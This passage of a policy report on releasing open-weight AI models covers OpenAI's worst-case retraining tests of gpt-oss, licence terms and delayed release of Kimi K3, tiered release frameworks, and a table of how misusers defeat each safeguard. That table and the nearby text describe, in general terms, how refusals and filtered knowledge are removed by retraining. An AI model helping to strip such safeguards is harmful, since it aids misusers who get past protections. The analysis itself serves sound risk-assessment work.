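The rule limits absolute danger and also weighs marginal risk. Both are necessary because small additions to risk can accumulate over a series of releases. OpenAI's comparison was also cautious in that it did not give the rival models the same extra training, which made them look weaker and gpt-oss's added risk look larger.

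The result is only an estimate of the worst case. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for real attacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Somebody may also invent better tools after the release, when the developer can no longer reverse its decision. OpenAI also chose the tests, set the danger threshold and decided whether its own model had passed. An outside examiner with full access to the weights could repeat the exercise before a release.

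### Licences, delays and tiers

A developer can attach conditions to a release, but many of them have little to do with misuse. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. An earlier Kimi licence, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), required very large businesses to display the model's name. Both terms protect Moonshot's commercial interests.

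Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited this. People who publish altered copies of a model may also leave out the original restrictions.

A licence could do more if it targeted the companies that host models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so most people who want to use it will have to pay a company to run it. A large hosting company has a reputation and assets to lose, unlike an anonymous criminal. Moonshot's licence already requires many of these companies to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot, and that agreement could also require them to identify customers and watch for misuse. This would not affect criminals who have enough hardware to run the model themselves.

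Moonshot also delayed the weights. It offered Kimi K3 only through its own service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised at launch. During such a period, a developer can see how people try to misuse the model, and outsiders can test it. The British and American government institutes published their assessment of K3's hacking ability four days before Moonshot released the weights. A delay of 11 days gives defenders little time to repair anything. Its main value is that the developer can still cancel the release, but that is harder after promising a date.

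Approving each person who downloads the weights is stricter, but Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within about a week under such a scheme. Two proposals from 2026 would match the form of release to how dangerous the model is.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a model in the green zone if the risk is acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. A model in the yellow zone should have a staged or restricted release, and one in the red zone should not be released. The framework cites the two-week partner test of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of structured release. Z.ai helped write the framework, so this is not an independent endorsement.

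MAIAM would have independent bodies place each AI system in one of three tiers. Systems for learning could have open weights, systems for research might require users to register, and the most powerful systems would have no public weights. The bodies would rate a system on capability, autonomy, the seriousness of its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. If t₁ to t₄ are the tiers these four ratings indicate, the system's tier is

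max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄).

One high rating is therefore enough to prevent open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro might fall into the top tier on autonomy alone, because it can work on a project for long periods without step-by-step instructions. If people have shown that they can remove a system's safeguards, the proposal also narrows access to that system or moves it up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Applied strictly, this rule would restrict most of today's capable open-weight models. No government has adopted the scheme, and a developer in a country that rejected it could still publish its weights.

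### Whom does each measure stop?

The measures differ in how much skill and money a misuser needs to get past them.

| Measure | Whom it may stop | How others get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and separate filters | Ordinary users | Brief retraining, or a copy that someone else has altered |
| Training against tampering | Ordinary users and some skilled developers | Further retraining |
| Filtering out specialised facts | Ordinary users and many skilled developers | Extensive retraining, or supplying the missing documents |
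| Filtering out hacking material | Few people, though it weakens the model somewhat for all of them | Relying on the model's general programming skill |
| Licence terms | Companies with assets or a reputation to lose | Ignoring the licence |
| Hosted use before release | People whom the provider detects | Waiting for the weights |
| Downloads for approved users | People who do not know a recipient | A leak |
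| Testing before release | Everyone, if the developer then withholds a dangerous model | Stealing the weights or finding a substitute |

Safeguards in released weights often stop protecting against ordinary users once somebody publishes an altered copy. This is likely to happen quickly with refusals, because many people can remove them and some want an unrestricted model for harmless reasons. Restoring biological knowledge that was thoroughly filtered out of the training data takes more work, and fewer people have a reason to do it. A state that restored it for a weapons programme would probably keep the altered model to itself.

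Platforms and hosting companies can refuse to carry altered copies, though this would mainly hinder opportunistic misusers. Researchers are developing hidden marks to help identify such copies by showing which model they came from, but people can remove the marks with some effort.
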